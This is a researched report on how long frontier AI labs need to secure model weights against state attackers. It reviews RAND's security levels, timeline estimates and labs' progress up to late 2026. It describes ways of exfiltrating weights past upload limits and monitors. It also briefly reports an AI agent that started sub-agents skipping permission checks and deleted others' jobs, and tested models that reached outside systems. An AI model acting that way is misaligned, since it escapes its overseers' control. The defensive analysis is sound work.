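# How long it takes to secure an AI lab against state attackers

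## The five security levels and what it means to reach one

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Their work produces very large files containing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Securing a lab against state attackers mainly means keeping foreign intelligence services from copying those files. How long that takes depends first on what counts as secure. The usual terms for describing this come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) based on interviews with about thirty experts in security and AI.

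A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with running costs of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The thief still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, but RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

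A company can change stolen passwords after an ordinary breach, but a lab cannot disable a stolen copy of a model. The copy runs on the thief's own machines, without the developer's safeguards, and the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that use is harder to monitor there than through an online service. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Securing a lab next year does not protect a model stolen this year, although that model will lose some of its value as newer ones overtake it.

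### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. It defines five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs against each category.

| Attack | Resources for one operation | Example attacker | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
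| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | A major criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with the backing of a state | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | SL4 |
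| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the most capable states, on one of its few top-priority operations | SL5 |

"Secure against states" can thus mean SL4 or SL5, which are far apart. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, each with a hundred times the budget. RAND's experts also scored how feasible particular attacks are, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Getting a trained agent hired by the target scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Getting into an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any other, scores 2 for both OC3 and OC4, and 4 for OC5. A lab could therefore stop a foreign intelligence service's routine operations and still fail to stop one that the service's government made a top priority.

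The definitions of SL4 and SL5 fall short of guaranteeing security. An SL4 system can "likely" thwart most OC4 operations. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations, a definition that *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) repeats from the earlier report. RAND's experts did not agree even on this. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

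Each level also combines a goal, which is to stop a certain class of attacker, with what RAND calls a benchmark, a list of the measures it considers the minimum for that goal. People often confuse the two. RAND does not offer the lists as a compliance regime, and a lab could complete every item and still fall short, or meet the goal by other means. The levels here cover only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a separate scale for research know-how, which people remember and share in conversation. A lab might sensibly aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how.

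### What each level adds

Each level's benchmark includes all the measures of the levels below it. The labs began with startup-grade security, which corresponds roughly to SL1 and SL2. At SL1, a company rents its servers from a standard cloud provider and relies on the provider's guards and locks. Employees log in through single sign-on, one account for all company systems, with a password and usually a code on their phone. The company installs updates on its devices within two weeks, or within a month where that is difficult. The security team may be one person. The weights are stored mostly, but not necessarily only, in the cloud, and the company simply trusts its staff to keep sensitive files on company machines.

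SL2 is largely the same approach done thoroughly. The weights stay on servers, staff log in with physical security keys, a response team is on call around the clock, and an outside firm tries to break in. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart described weights that still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops, which SL2 rules out. The whole relevant development team can still access the weights. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2's threat model, though it calls them one of the level's biggest risks.

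At SL3 the lab has to defend itself against its own employees. It gathers the weights in a few centrally managed places, and staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests that no more than 50 people have direct access on an isolated network and no more than 20 be able to make copies. The security team grows to two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger. SL3 also introduces independent security layers, each of which the lab believes would hold even if all the others failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately. RAND recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because state attackers hold stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers do not yet know about. The doubling is based on expert judgement rather than a formula.

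At SL4, the lab stops trusting software and general-purpose machines at the points that matter most and builds its safeguards there into hardware. The weights go into a physically separate store. Requests reach it through simple specialised chips that cannot run arbitrary code, and the monitoring logs leave over a one-way link so that an intruder cannot edit them. Ordinary encryption cannot protect the weights while the model is running because, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference, the calculations need direct access to their values. RAND's solution is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the data isolated and encrypted even from whoever operates the machine. SL4 also needs about 100 security staff, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level attacks. Management must let them overrule product teams, which may be the hardest requirement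 for a company racing its competitors.

At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve users. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and no more than 50 gigabytes of data leave the network in a month. If the system breaks down, it stays down until staff can repair it within the rules. For the copies that serve users, RAND proposes a tamper-proof device that would run the model without releasing its weights, much as existing devices guard the master keys of internet encryption. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

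### Four meanings of "reached"

Someone who says that a lab could reach SL4 in two years may have any of four events in mind:

- the technology exists, so that a lab could obtain it;
- the lab has installed the measure on its own systems;
- the whole level is in force, with every measure working on every copy of the weights;
- an outsider has tested the result and confirmed it.

Years can separate these events, even for a simple measure such as a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight store. A chatbot's answers are small and its weights are huge, so a low enough limit lets the answers through but makes copying the weights impractically slow. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in February 2024 that such a limit might hold even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers.

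*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an attacker could hide a one-terabyte model in a busy service's ordinary traffic and extract all of it in about a day. For SL4, RAND suggests that all connections together carry out no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 140 megabytes a day, so a full copy would take 20 years. But a compressed or partial copy may serve a thief nearly as well, and RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, the theft would take two years instead of 20, unless the lab tightens the limit to match.

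The technology for this is old. RAND's own example is a cable with limited bandwidth.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had limited outbound traffic as part of ASL-3, a company standard whose security measures were aimed at non-state attackers. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* cites these controls as an example of the 2024 proposal in use. But the limits were not yet at full strength. Anthropic wrote that it expected to lower them "over time" to the point where undetected theft would be very difficult.

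Serving customers makes strict limits on outgoing data hard to apply. Rinberg and colleagues note that hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of the data centres that serve models, more than a thousand times what RAND's example would let out for a one-terabyte model. A lab could split its service among many small stores, each with its own limit, but an attacker who got into all of them could take a small part of the model from each at once. A lab could also check the traffic for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues do this by rerunning the model on a separate trusted system and looking for answers it would not normally have produced. In their tests, this slowed the hidden leak at least 200-fold, which would stretch a one-day theft to more than 200 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether a commercial service can operate under strict limits at all. The cable technology can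 be decades old, but it is unclear when a lab could use it properly while still serving customers.

A lab that gets there still has not reached SL4, because one forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected server makes the limit irrelevant. RAND's experts gave OC4 and OC5 attackers the top score for exploiting such copies. A lab reaches a level only when the slowest of its required measures is in place, and it can lose that level later, for instance by opening a new data centre and connecting it carelessly.

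The last step in reaching a level is outside confirmation. For SL4, RAND wants a red team, a group hired to attack the system, with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. To test the data limit, the team would start inside the weight store and try every route out. Testers cannot rehearse an operation with a thousand people and a billion dollars, so confirmation at SL5 will probably always be weaker than at SL3. A lab also cannot cite the absence of known thefts as evidence that it is secure, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

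### Lead time and critical path

Lead time is the time from deciding on a measure to having it in working use. A password rule may take a day. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on the buildings, hardware purchases and organisational skills that a lab has to plan years ahead. A lab has readiness if it puts these slow parts in place early, so that it can move to a higher security level quickly when it needs to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this preserving "optionality".

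The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets the shortest possible duration of a programme. To limit the data leaving its weight store, a lab must first find every copy of the weights, then move them into a few stores, then route all connections through a line with limited capacity before testers can attack the result. Staff training can go on alongside these steps, so finishing it early would not bring the end date forward.

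## Expert estimates of how long the top levels take

Few people have estimated how many years it would take to reach SL4 or SL5, and nearly all of the estimates are for SL5. The most quoted is five years, usually credited to RAND. RAND did publish that number, but its claim was weaker than most later versions.

### Where the five years comes from

The chapter on security levels in RAND's 2024 report doesn't estimate how many years it takes to reach each level. RAND calls SL5 "currently not possible" and expects labs to need help from the national security community to reach it. The conclusion says only that some of the efforts "may require years to implement". Appendix B describes each measure in detail but gives no lead times.

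The five-year figure comes from the report's summary, where RAND writes that developing, implementing and deploying the critical measures against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". Five years is only an example, and the summary doesn't indicate how much shorter or longer the work might take. The estimate also covers only the critical measures, a smaller set than the full SL5 list. RAND's examples of work to begin soon are physical limits on bandwidth, hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, and isolated networks for training and research.

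RAND's five-year estimate also has no start date. RAND advises labs to begin soon and doubts that they will do so unprompted, so the five years run from whenever the work begins. If work had begun when the report came out in mid-2024, the five years would end in mid-2029. A programme that started in December 2026 would end in late 2031.

In February 2024, when RAND had published only a ten-page interim version of its report, Jeffrey Ladish told a conference audience in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that, according to RAND, some of the necessary research and development might take "as long as five years". Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and he worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. He said he did not know enough to judge the figure and invited his listeners to prove it wrong. In his recap, he said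 it could take five years "to get to Security Level 5".

Under the first claim, a lab that has spent five years still has to buy the equipment, put up the buildings and install everything, whereas under the second it has finished that work. A computer-generated summary posted under the written version of the talk combined the two claims into five years of research and "massive investment" leading to SL5.

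SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, a 2024 trade press article based on an interview with two of RAND's authors, reported that the necessary measures "could take five years to implement". This version omits the development work and the "e.g." in the original estimate.

RAND's own wording is the safest to use. As an illustration, RAND gives perhaps five years from the start of serious work until the critical measures are in place. This leaves open when the whole level would be in force or when an outside team would have tested it.

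The same summary gives a shorter estimate for eight urgent measures, most of which RAND considers feasible "within about a year given prioritization". The measures include gathering the weights in a few monitored places, cutting the number of people with access, starting an insider threat programme and hiring outside attackers to test the defences. Most of these belong to SL3, but the list also includes confidential computing, an SL4 measure that RAND marks as harder than the rest.

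RAND published estimates of about a year for much of SL3 and perhaps five years for the critical parts of SL5, but none for SL4, the level that should stop a foreign intelligence service's routine operations. The natural guess is between one and five years. RAND gives one hint in its advice to labs that need to climb several levels quickly. It calls "a few years" a short time for this and tells such labs to start the slow measures of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones. A lab that finished each level before starting the next would presumably take longer.

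### What the interviews can support

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and four more had previously worked at such companies. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The people RAND thanks by name include Jason Clinton, who leads Anthropic's security team, and Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director. RAND does not link anyone to a particular opinion.

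RAND asked experts to score how feasible each attack was, showed them the provisional results, collected corrections and then held workshops where they could argue in person. Each score stood for a range of probabilities that an operation would succeed. A 1 meant up to 20 percent, and a 5 meant more than 80 percent.

The report describes no such procedure for its time estimate. The questions RAND published from its first interviews cover routes of attack, protective measures, priorities and costs, but not how long anything would take. Some experts may have volunteered an opinion, since the conversations ranged beyond those questions, but RAND does not explain who proposed five years or how many others agreed. The five-year figure is therefore less well supported than the feasibility scores.

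The experts also disagreed in ways that matter for the schedule. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some considered the SL3 measures sufficient, which would make a lab safe from states after perhaps a year or two of determined work. Others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation, so in their view a lab would never be safe from one. An estimate of five years falls between these views, but neither group would have reason to accept it as a compromise.

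Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab must cut the number drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A lab making this cut will probably need to rebuild its research tools first. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights. A lab could save the time needed to replace that software if the experts who opposed the cut are right.

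The experts also agreed more easily on which measures belonged on the lists than on which ones provided most of the protection. If a handful did, a lab could install those first and be fairly safe long before it completed the level. It is unclear from RAND's interviews which measures those would be.

### Whether SL5 is reachable at all

The view that nothing stops a top-priority operation has also come up in online discussions about AI safety. One participant proposed that an attempt to steal the weights should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years, even if the theft were among the Chinese government's top three priorities. He took this standard to be roughly SL5. A critic replied that nobody could reasonably expect a file in use to meet it.

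The standard still allows a substantial risk of theft. If the risk is the same every year, an 80 percent chance of keeping the weights secure for two years means about an 11 percent chance of theft in any one year and a 43 percent chance over five years.

Much of the critic's argument depends on the model being "in use". A lab could lock a hard drive in a vault, but a model that earns money has to sit in the memory of many machines, answer strangers' requests all day and run on software that engineers keep changing. The critic also objected to security levels themselves, because the documents that define them tend to treat security as enforcing a policy. A lab could enforce its policy perfectly and still lose the weights in a way that nobody had thought of when writing the policy.

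Past thefts give the critic some support. Ladish cites the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter, on which the United States had spent more than $50 billion, and of 22 million personnel records, which Chinese state hackers took from the US government. The owners had strong reasons to protect both. But the F-35 thieves got in through the less secure companies among the many that worked on the aircraft. An SL5 lab would keep its weights in very few places and cut the connections to them, so the comparison does not show that a purpose-built site would fail.

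Part of the disagreement is about the standard. RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that a lab could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations. A system that stopped six out of ten would arguably qualify. If three states each made one independent attempt, that system would stop all three only about one time in five. Someone could therefore accept that SL5 is achievable as RAND defines it and still agree with the critic that the weights would probably be stolen.

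### Nevo's two-to-three-year sprint

The timelines published in 2025 were shorter than earlier ones. Unlike the earlier timelines, they were targets set in proposals for programmes.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wrote *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In the essay, he proposed a two-to-three-year national effort directed by the White House. He wrote that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would "still be years away" from being able to do it.

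The sprint aims at readiness, so the government and the companies would not necessarily deploy all the tools they developed. Nevo argues that this would not in itself slow AI progress, which makes it easier for competing companies to accept. Readiness is also a smaller task than deployment, because a country could complete the sprint without any lab operating at SL5.

Nevo wants research on secure chips and clusters to reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5, and preferably higher, on the nine-level scale US agencies use to rate how mature a technology is. At Level 5, engineers have tested the components in realistic conditions, but the technology is still several levels short of a finished product in daily use.

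For buildings, the essay proposes a sequence:

- a feasibility study, which would also look at whether existing sites could be converted;
- small pilot facilities that run trained models but cannot train large new ones;
- full-scale SL5 data centres, owned by the government and costing tens of billions of dollars.

Each stage depends on the one before, and full-scale construction would start only after prototypes succeed. The essay gives no dates for the stages. A study and a pilot might fit into two or three years, but the full-scale centres seem unlikely to be finished in that time too.

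The pilots could be useful sooner than that. Nevo suggests that they could house a model in an emergency, if it turns out after training to need the highest protection. That model might then have something close to SL5 protection years before the lab that made it does.

Nevo also calls for more outside confirmation than the others do. He wants the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. Commercial testers cannot reproduce some of the methods that states use.

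### The SL5 Task Force

The other main source of dates is the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Phil Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology. In her May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart described its mission as giving US labs the option to deploy SL5 within three years, ideally sooner. She also said that the work "needs to happen in one to two years" and that it was probably about three years late.

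Thiergart's shorter figure of one to two years reflects how soon labs would need SL5, not how fast anyone could build it. She had just mentioned *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, and said that human-level AI might be less than two years away. If that was right, protection that took three years would come too late.

The deadline also affects what the task force means by SL5. Thiergart said there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States or to staff the labs entirely with US citizens, so other controls would have to compensate. This is a reasonable way to plan under pressure, but the task force's three years and RAND's five may not cover the same security measures.

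Thiergart also listed several open problems. It was unclear whether a lab could keep serving users at all at SL5, and nobody had yet worked out a radically simpler set of software and hardware for training. RAND had deliberately left out measures that needed novel research, and Ladish had called the problem solvable without new fundamental science. These positions are compatible, because a problem may need no new science and still need a great deal of engineering, which is hard to schedule before engineers know what the solution looks like.

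The task force's target is 2028/2029, and it says a prepared lab should be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Three years from Thiergart's talk is May 2028, near the start of the target range. The end of the range is more than four and a half years after the talk, close to RAND's five years.

With the six months added, the level could be in force in mid-2028 if everything went well, or in mid-2030 if the preparations lasted until the end of 2029. Both dates assume that the lab makes the decision as soon as it can, although the purpose of preparing is to let it postpone that decision.

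The task force published the first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in 2026. A lab that started planning the slow measures then would have about two to three years before the target date.

### What changed in 2026

RAND revised its most pessimistic statement in August 2026. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed from the start to run trained models at SL5 and concludes that they "can be built today with proven technologies". The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects some of them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proof to check the most critical components.

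This is only a partial departure from RAND's view two years earlier that SL5 was impossible for the time being, because the new facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use. They would protect models after training but not during it. The 2024 report was especially pessimistic about securing models that interact with the internet, and the new facilities would avoid much of that problem by limiting connections.

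The design also addresses part of the critic's objection about files in use, because it reduces the number of ways to use the model. It helps much less if a lab wants to serve millions of customers and update its software every week.

RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, which places the project near the start of Nevo's sequence. Its report changes the answer to whether the technology exists, at least for this one purpose, but gives no timeline for construction or any other later step.

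The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that a panel of experts prepares for governments, estimates that the work on supply chains and facilities "would likely take years", but does not give a precise number either.

The table compares the estimates. "Reached" can refer to any of four events, and the last column shows which one each estimate is about.

| Source | Basis | Level | Time given | Event |
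|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Authors' judgement after 32 interviews | Urgent measures, mostly SL3 | About a year, if a priority | Measures installed |
| RAND, 2024 | Illustration in the report's summary | Critical measures for SL5 | "e.g., five years" from the start of work | Measures installed |
| Ladish, February 2024 | Repeats RAND | SL5 | Up to five years | Some of the technology exists; in his recap, the level is in force |
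| Nevo, 2025 | Proposal for a government programme | SL5 | Two to three years | Technology exists, probably with pilot sites |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Task force's mission | SL5 | Within three years; one to two needed | Readiness: technology exists and slow parts are in place |
| SL5 Task Force | Target | SL5 | 2028/2029, then up to six months | Readiness, then the level in force |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Review of evidence | Supply chains and facilities | "Years" | Measures installed |
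| RAND, August 2026 | Engineering design | SL5, for running trained models only | Buildable now; no duration | Technology exists |

The last of the four events, outside confirmation, has no date in any row.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

The table has eight rows but far fewer independent opinions, because most of the numbers come from two groups of people who share a vocabulary and probably many contacts. Nevo led the 2024 study, wrote the sprint proposal and, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), directs the centre that produced the data-centre report. Ladish relied on RAND for his number and said talking to its authors had influenced his thinking a lot. The task force also took its definition of SL5 from RAND. The press and podcasts went to the same people; for example, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published a long interview with Nevo, *Sella Nevo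 on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

These experts are also advocating for action. Nevo wants a federal programme, Thiergart wants incentives and funding, and Ladish wants a partnership between government and industry. A target date has to be close enough to seem relevant and distant enough to seem possible, and neither requirement has much to do with how long construction takes. It is hard to tell which way this biases the estimates, since a long one supported the case for starting immediately in 2024 and a short one supported the case that the effort was not hopeless in 2025.

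There is little record to check these estimates against. Only RAND's estimate of about a year for the urgent measures has clearly reached its end date, in mid-2025. At about that time, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. That looks slower than RAND estimated, but RAND had assumed that labs would make the work a priority. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they did, so it is difficult to show that the estimate was wrong.

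All the time estimates for SL5 are similarly conditional on somebody paying for the work and pushing it through. Ladish thought that existing incentives might get labs to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but were very unlikely to get them to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of a lab's budget, though he admitted that he had no well-grounded estimate. Nevo says companies underinvest in security because they bear only a fraction of the harm if someone compromises their systems, and because a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't will fall behind them. Someone could therefore accept that SL5 takes three years of work and still expect no lab to have it in 2030.

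None of the sources gives a range with probabilities, such as a date by which there is an even chance of reaching SL5. Without one, it is unclear whether RAND's five years and the task force's three conflict, because three years could be the optimistic end of a range with five in the middle. The two figures also have different endpoints, since RAND's runs until the critical measures are deployed and the task force's until labs are able to deploy them.

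## How far frontier AI labs have moved since 2022

The dates forecast for SL5 have not arrived yet, so the best way to check the forecasts is to look at how fast the labs have moved so far. This section is largely about Anthropic because much of the public detail concerns that company.

### From two part-time staff to ASL-3

In 2022 Anthropic had two people working on security, both part-time. By headcount, that put it at SL1, the lowest of RAND's security levels, where RAND allows for a security team of one. By early 2024 it had a few dozen security staff, roughly RAND's benchmark for SL3. Its staffing had probably risen about two levels in two years, but its defences took longer because the new staff still had to build them.

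Anthropic defined its ASL-3 standard in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous a model could be. It activated the standard 20 months later, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. This is only a rough lead time, because some of the work may have started before the policy came out, and the activation date depended at least as much on the model's release as on the state of the defences. Anthropic was still tightening some of the measures, such as the limits on outbound traffic, when it activated the standard.

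The company said at the time that ASL-3 comprised more than 100 security controls. Two people have to approve access to the weights, for example, and company machines run only software on an approved list. A fuller description appeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August. According to a summary on a security blog, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the appendix on weight security names ten controls:

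- approval by two people for access to the weights;
- limits on how much data can leave;
- a list of approved software;
- hardware security keys for logging in;
- checks on which devices may connect;
- restrictions on where in the cloud files may be stored;
- a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts;
- a network divided into separate segments;
- central monitoring that looks for unusual behaviour;
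- refusal of sensitive commands from unapproved locations.

Most of Anthropic's ten controls are well-established corporate security practices, applied strictly. They include neither the confidential computing nor the purpose-built weight store that RAND requires at SL4. Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the controls but redacted those caveats from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell which six are weaker than they sound.

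### The attackers ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop criminal hackers, hacktivists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover states that use new chains of zero-days, or what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. The version of the policy that took effect in May 2025 defines these insiders as employees who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That could include a large share of an AI company's research staff. Anthropic narrowed this part of the standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3.

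SL3 on RAND's scale covers insiders with real access, so a lab could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic wrote in its August report that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop the attackers it had placed out of scope. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its competitors are no better, and it cannot inspect their systems, but I know of no lab that has claimed otherwise.

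### Anthropic's emergency effort in 2026

Anthropic's largest known push on security came almost a year after it activated ASL-3. In April 2026, it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but wrote that the standard of rigour they reflected "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

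Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that the security team began directing in early April. The effort took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

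If all 150 engineers stayed for two and a half months, they put in about 30 years of work, some of it on reliability and privacy. Through this work, Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity and retired old infrastructure.

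If Anthropic had to set its clusters to block outbound traffic in 2026, at least some of them had not been doing so the year before, while ASL-3 was in force. In 2024, RAND listed cutting access to the weights among its urgent measures, most of which it expected to take about a year. Anthropic activated ASL-3 almost exactly a year after RAND published the list, but it was still cutting access a year after that.

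Anthropic says the effort overlooked model evaluations, especially those that outside companies run. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models being tested had gained access to other organisations' real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to its own incidents, which began in a test environment that a third party had misconfigured.

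### Known breaches

The confirmed breaches of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken names, email addresses and other account details of some of its business users from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. In October 2026, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #192*, a team of friendly hackers got into Anthropic's internal messaging service, Slack, through weaknesses at third parties.

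None of these accounts mentions stolen weights, and Anthropic says the contractors reached neither weights nor customer data. The contractor case is still worrying because Anthropic's own monitoring had not flagged the access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the first warning was a tip from outside, after the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic then shut off the access within 90 minutes.

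Something similar happened inside Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. No automated system monitored the employee's AI use or the new agents. Anthropic discovered the new agents only because one deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

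The filters that The Next Web reported on are another safeguard that was announced but did not work everywhere. From May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, to April 2026, traffic from its data-labelling vendors ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have caught. Anthropic's later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. The classifiers protect against misuse rather than theft, but a lab could lose one of its weight-security measures in the same way without noticing.

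### What the other labs have promised

The other large American developers have published less about the security measures they have installed, but the frameworks they issued in 2025 show their goals. Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly, recommending SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate that research. It also argued that one company's security does much less good if its competitors do not match it.

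OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a set of security controls for models that reach "High" capability. For the next tier, "Critical", OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate controls. Meta said it would restrict its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and protect them from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI said its security could stop a motivated non-state actor, which is close to the aim of ASL-3.

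These frameworks are promises about what a company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous enough, and none sets a date for reaching SL4 or SL5. A lab that follows one has little reason to start multi-year security measures until its models approach the threshold, when it may be too late to finish them.

### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with security reviews of the companies placed both at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has researched how well the two labs protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

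Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Anthropic's objection is serious, but it does not show that the rating was too low, because an assessor without access can miss weaknesses as well as a company's secret defences. Outsiders could not see the unmonitored agents or the missing classifiers, and for a time Anthropic did not know about them either.

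The rating also fits what Anthropic had already published. The company's own documents describe a standard that is aimed at non-state attackers and does not cover the best-placed insiders, so someone who read only those documents could reasonably conclude that the company was just below SL3. This makes the rating more believable, but the reviewers could have relied on Anthropic's earlier descriptions of the same standard, so the reviews and the August report may not be independent evidence.

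A single rating also hides differences within a lab. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the level describes the labs rather than their models. A company might guard its newest model much better than its older ones.

### Levels per month

Three judgements, made over almost three years, place the labs on RAND's scale.

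| Date | Who judged | Basis | Labs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Personal guess | Leading labs | SL2 to SL3 |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Personal guess | Most frontier labs | Finishing SL2, moving into SL3 |
| December 2026 | Reviews reported by the Financial Times | Without access to internal systems, according to Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | At or just below SL3 |

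The first and last judgements are 34 months apart. On the most generous reading, the labs rose one level in that time, from SL2 to SL3. If they started halfway between the two, they gained half a level. If Ladish's upper figure was right and the labs are now just below SL3, they gained nothing.

A lab at SL3 in December 2026 that moved up one level every 34 months would reach SL4 in October 2029 and SL5 in August 2032. At half that speed, it would reach SL4 in August 2032 and SL5 in April 2038. Even at the faster rate, it would miss the SL5 Task Force's 2028/2029 target.

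Counting from 2022 changes the result only slightly. If having two part-time security staff put Anthropic at SL1 then, the company has climbed about two levels in at most 59 months, or about one every two and a half years. But nobody appears to have rated the company at the time, and a small security team does not prove that the rest of its security was at SL1.

### Reasons to distrust the rate

The measurements are crude. If the first and last judgements could each be wrong by half a level, a measured gain of one level could be a true gain of anywhere from zero to two levels. The judges also looked at different groups of companies. The few labs that Thiergart thought might be further ahead may not have included OpenAI or Anthropic.

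The steps between levels are also unequal. The attacker's budget grows ten times as much between SL4 and SL5 as between SL3 and SL4, and the kind of work changes too. A lab can get most of the way to SL3 with software, procedures and hiring, but SL4 requires specialised hardware and SL5 requires an isolated, guarded site. The work for SL3 gives no basis for estimating how long the work for SL4 or SL5 will take, so the dates for those two levels are illustrations, not forecasts.

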